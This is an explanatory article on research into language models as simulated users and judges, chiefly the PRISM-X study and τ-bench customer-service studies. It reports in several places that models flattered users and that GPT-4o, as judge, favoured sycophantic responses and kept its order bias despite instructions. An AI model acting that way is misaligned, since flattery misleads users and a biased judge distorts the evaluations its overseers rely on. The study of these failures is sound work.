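Each participant completed four sessions: one on any topic, one on their values, one on a controversial subject and one on their emotional wellbeing. They didn't know which model was which. They typed an opening message, saw the four models' responses side by side and picked a favorite. The shares in the table come from these picks. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked the conversations and rated each from 0 to 100.

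People clearly preferred the two models trained on PRISM data. They rated the personal model only about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, and the two didn't differ significantly in how often people ranked them first.

GPT-4o simulated each participant using their demographic details, self-description and written wishes for AI behavior. In the transcript condition, it read the four conversations from one of that person's sessions and ranked them. In the conversation condition, it received only the topic instructions, held its own conversations with the four models for as many turns as the person had, and then ranked those. Kirk and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4o began with the person's own opening message. They compared the rankings from 1,855 sessions in which every model responded properly.

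### A nearly correct order

To get an overall ranking, Kirk and colleagues used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to longer rankings. It gives each model a worth $w$ and treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the favorite from all four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on.

$$P(A \succ B \succ C \succ D) = \frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B+w_C+w_D} \cdot \frac{w_B}{w_B+w_C+w_D} \cdot \frac{w_C}{w_C+w_D}$$

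They estimated the four worths from human rankings and again from simulated ones, then compared the two sets:

| Simulated participant | Correlation with human worths | Difference from the human order |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the person's transcripts | 0.99 | top two swapped |
| Holds new conversations | 0.98 | none |
| Holds new conversations from the person's opening message | 0.95 | bottom two swapped |

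These correlations are less impressive than they look because they cover only four models, two of which were clearly better than the others. Even swapping the top two models' shares of people's first choices gives a correlation of 0.91 with the original shares. The experiment's correlations also aren't comparable with AlpacaFarm's 0.98, which is a rank correlation over ten systems. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.8.

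The human margin between the top two was so small that another group of participants might also have reversed their order, so the swap is hardly a mistake. But a researcher who wanted to know whether personal training is worth the effort would have got a different answer from each condition.

A shared preference for long responses probably explains much of the match. In the human data, each additional 100 characters raised the odds that a conversation ranked first by about 15%, and simulated participants had nearly the same preference. First responses averaged about 355 characters from the two trained models, 306 from the generic model and 262 from the prompted one. Ranking the models by length alone would therefore give the human order, apart from the near tie between the two trained models. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the trained models' advantage in first-place rankings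 shrank from odds of 1.6 and 1.7 to about 1.2 for both, and the prompted model's disadvantage disappeared.

People and simulated participants also both favored specific responses and sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. Simulated participants in the conversation condition favored sycophancy slightly more than people did. People liked responses that treated them as a friend, but GPT-4o in the conversation condition did not.

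### Poor predictions for individuals

To measure how well a simulated ranking matched the same person's ranking, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. If $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and random ranking gives 0 on average.

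| Source of the ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Person's favorite identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the person's transcripts | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o holding new conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |

To measure human consistency, Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's 0–100 ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave in the same session. This is a generous standard because people gave both answers close together and were judging the same conversations. Their consistency would probably have been lower if they had repeated the task weeks later. The standard is even less suitable as a ceiling for the conversation condition, since a person who held four new conversations might also have preferred a different model.

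GPT-4o can also be compared with a judge that ignores the individual and gives everyone the overall human ranking. Relative to the generic model, the odds of being ranked first were 1.7 for the personal model, 1.6 for the pooled model and 0.8 for the prompted one. If the same odds govern the lower places, this judge would have a tau of about 0.22 and identify a third of people's favorites. GPT-4o with the transcripts therefore did about as well as this judge on the full ranking and better at identifying favorites. In the conversation condition, it did no better than the judge on either measure.

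Tau was still about 0.1 when the conversation began with the person's own opening message, so GPT-4o's choice of different topics does not fully explain the conversation condition's poor result.

Order effects were a larger problem. Simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm favored the first response, and GPT-4o did the same here even though its prompt included an instruction not to let the order bias its ranking:

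| Who ranked the models | First-placed model ranked best | Last-placed model ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o reading transcripts | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o holding new conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

Without an order effect, all of these figures would be close to 25%. The person's favorite model appeared last in GPT-4o's list about a quarter of the time. Since GPT-4o ranked the last model best in only 7.2% of sessions, it could have identified the favorite in at most 29% of the sessions where the favorite appeared last. The bias may be stronger in the conversation condition because GPT-4o's own conversations were more alike, which made the models harder to tell apart.

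### How wrong predictions can add up to a correct ranking

Suppose 1,000 people compare two models, and 700 prefer A while 300 prefer B. Three simulators predict each person's choice:

| Simulator | Individual predictions that are correct | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 700 votes to A and 300 to B, but assigns them to people at random | 58% | 700 | 300 |
| Gets 40% of people wrong, regardless of which model they prefer | 60% | 540 | 460 |
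| Gets 400 people wrong, all of whom prefer A | 60% | 300 | 700 |

All three predict individuals poorly, and the third is as accurate as the second. But the third ranks the models wrongly because all its mistakes favor B.

Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order of the models in every session. As in AlpacaFarm, this turned GPT-4o's bias toward the first model into random error, so it did not ruin the overall ranking.

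Random errors can still make a small difference undetectable. The odds above imply that people would choose the personal model over the pooled one about 51.5% of the time. A simulator that got 40% of choices wrong at random would reduce this to 50.3%, which is far too close to 50% to detect a preference with 1,855 sessions.

How much a simulator needs to know about individual users also depends on the kind of preference. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that only 9% of users prefer shorter responses, while 46% dislike emoji. A simulator that gives everyone the same taste for length will be right about most people, and its errors will have little effect on a ranking that depends on length. Giving everyone the same taste for emoji doesn't work, so the simulator would have to know which users like them.

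A correct overall ranking may also be of little use to an individual. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The individual rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of only 0.04 when computed with Bradley-Terry scores, but 0.43 with Elo, a rating system from chess. Such a large difference between two ways of scoring the same votes suggests that individual rankings are unstable, so some of the apparent differences in users' preferences are probably noise.

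In other settings, simulated people's errors don't average out. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) simulated survey participants by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 164 new measures, such as willingness to share a news article, the simulated and real answers had an average correlation of 0.20. The simulated group averages were also off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues point out is about as imprecise as asking only ten people. Adding more simulated people would not fix this. Personal information improved accuracy only slightly, from 73.4% with none to 74.6% with demographic details alone and 74.8% with all the answers.

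PRISM-X compared models with one another, so it would have missed an error that raised all four scores equally. Peng and colleagues used a harder test by comparing averages directly.

### Simulated users hold different conversations

In the conversation condition, GPT-4o played both the judge and the user. As a user, it tended to choose familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only the human participants brought up abortion, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, immigration to the UK, or events after GPT-4o's training, such as the assassination of Charlie Kirk. The researchers suggest that safety training discourages GPT-4o from raising sensitive subjects.

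Simulated users also resembled one another far more than real users did. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most. Testing with simulated users could therefore make a model seem safer for people in distress than it is, because the tests would cover only a narrow range of the situations they bring up.

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits:

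| Trait | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or agreeing too readily with the model | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Treating the model as a friend | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Sharing personal information | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Repeating their profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Writing naturally | 7.3 | 2.3 |

GPT-4o wrote polished prose even though the prompt asked for casual messages of no more than 50 words. GPT-5.4 was less consistent when scoring the naturalness of the simulated messages, but this inconsistency is too small to explain a gap of five points.

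The four models gave these simulated users responses that were more flattering, more specific and much more opinionated than those they gave people, although about the same length. So even a perfect judge in the conversation condition would have been judging behavior that real users don't see.

Flattery also developed differently during conversations with people and with simulated users. Kirk and colleagues scored each turn in the two trained models' conversations, then estimated how the user's message related to the model's reply, holding the model's previous score constant. Each extra point of flattery in the user's message was associated with 0.15 more points in the model's reply when the user was a person, but 0.08 fewer when the user was simulated. The association for friendliness was also positive with people and negative with simulated users. In both groups, users were slightly more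 flattering after a more flattering reply from the model.

The effects are small and don't prove that the user's flattery caused the change. About 90% of human conversations received the lowest possible score for user flattery, so the human estimate depends heavily on the rest. But a researcher who used simulated users to study whether people and models encourage each other's flattery would have found the opposite of the pattern in the human conversations.

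### Limits of the comparison

PRISM-X tests simulated users and judges but not simulated training labels, because its personal and pooled models were trained on human preferences. Its results therefore can't show whether training on GPT-4o's labels would have produced equally good models, or whether overoptimization would have begun at the same point.

The simulator was also basic. GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by 2026, and it had only a written profile of each person. PRISM also contains the participants' past ratings, which might have improved the predictions, as past judgments did when He and colleagues simulated individual annotators. Outdated profiles are a less likely explanation for the poor predictions, since 92% of participants agreed that what they wrote in 2023 still described their preferences.

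Kirk and colleagues present their results as a test of a common method rather than the best that simulation can do. They recommend shuffling the order of the models, starting some conversations from current news, and adjusting simulated users to write more like people. Their results most strongly support the first recommendation. Starting from people's real opening messages did not improve the predictions, though it could widen the range of topics.

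### Simulated customers who are too cooperative

Simulated users can also distort tests that measure whether a task gets done. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, tests AI agents on customer-service requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The agent can look up and edit records, and a language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

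The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer than with people. The rate was lower with four models built specifically to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

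The transcripts suggest why simulated customers are easier to serve. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one person replied only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered the same question in full sentences, added that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49%. People also complained more openly when something went wrong.

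Simulated customers were also too generous when they judged the agent. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed averaged 1.1 points higher than people's on a three-point scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so subtracting the same amount from every answer wouldn't correct its ratings.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 mini more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The model became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as they did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the study's 100-point index. The test covered only one prompt and 50 tasks, but it shows that correcting one difference from people can make another worse.

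The human success rate also depends on screening, because Zhou and colleagues used only the conversations that passed GPT-5's quality screen. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, including six that one of the researchers would have accepted. If the screening removed unusually brief or uncooperative customers, the real gap between people and simulators could be larger than the study found.

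A higher success rate does not necessarily change which agent ranks first. If simulated customers added ten points to every agent's score, the order would stay the same. But an agent that struggles with vague or impatient customers would probably gain more and could move ahead of a better one. People tested only one agent in this study, so the results can't show how often that happens. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

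The direction of the error can also vary with the task. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They grouped the tasks by how often GPT-4o succeeded as the agent when it also played the customer. On tasks where it had failed all five times, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The first result is partly due to selection, because tasks chosen for five failures in a row tend to look easier on any new attempt, but selection doesn't explain the second result as easily.

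Seshadri and colleagues also found that the choice of simulator changed the agent's success rate by up to nine points, and that simulated customers represented some groups better than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, so a developer who relied on simulated customers would have overlooked the people the agent served worst.
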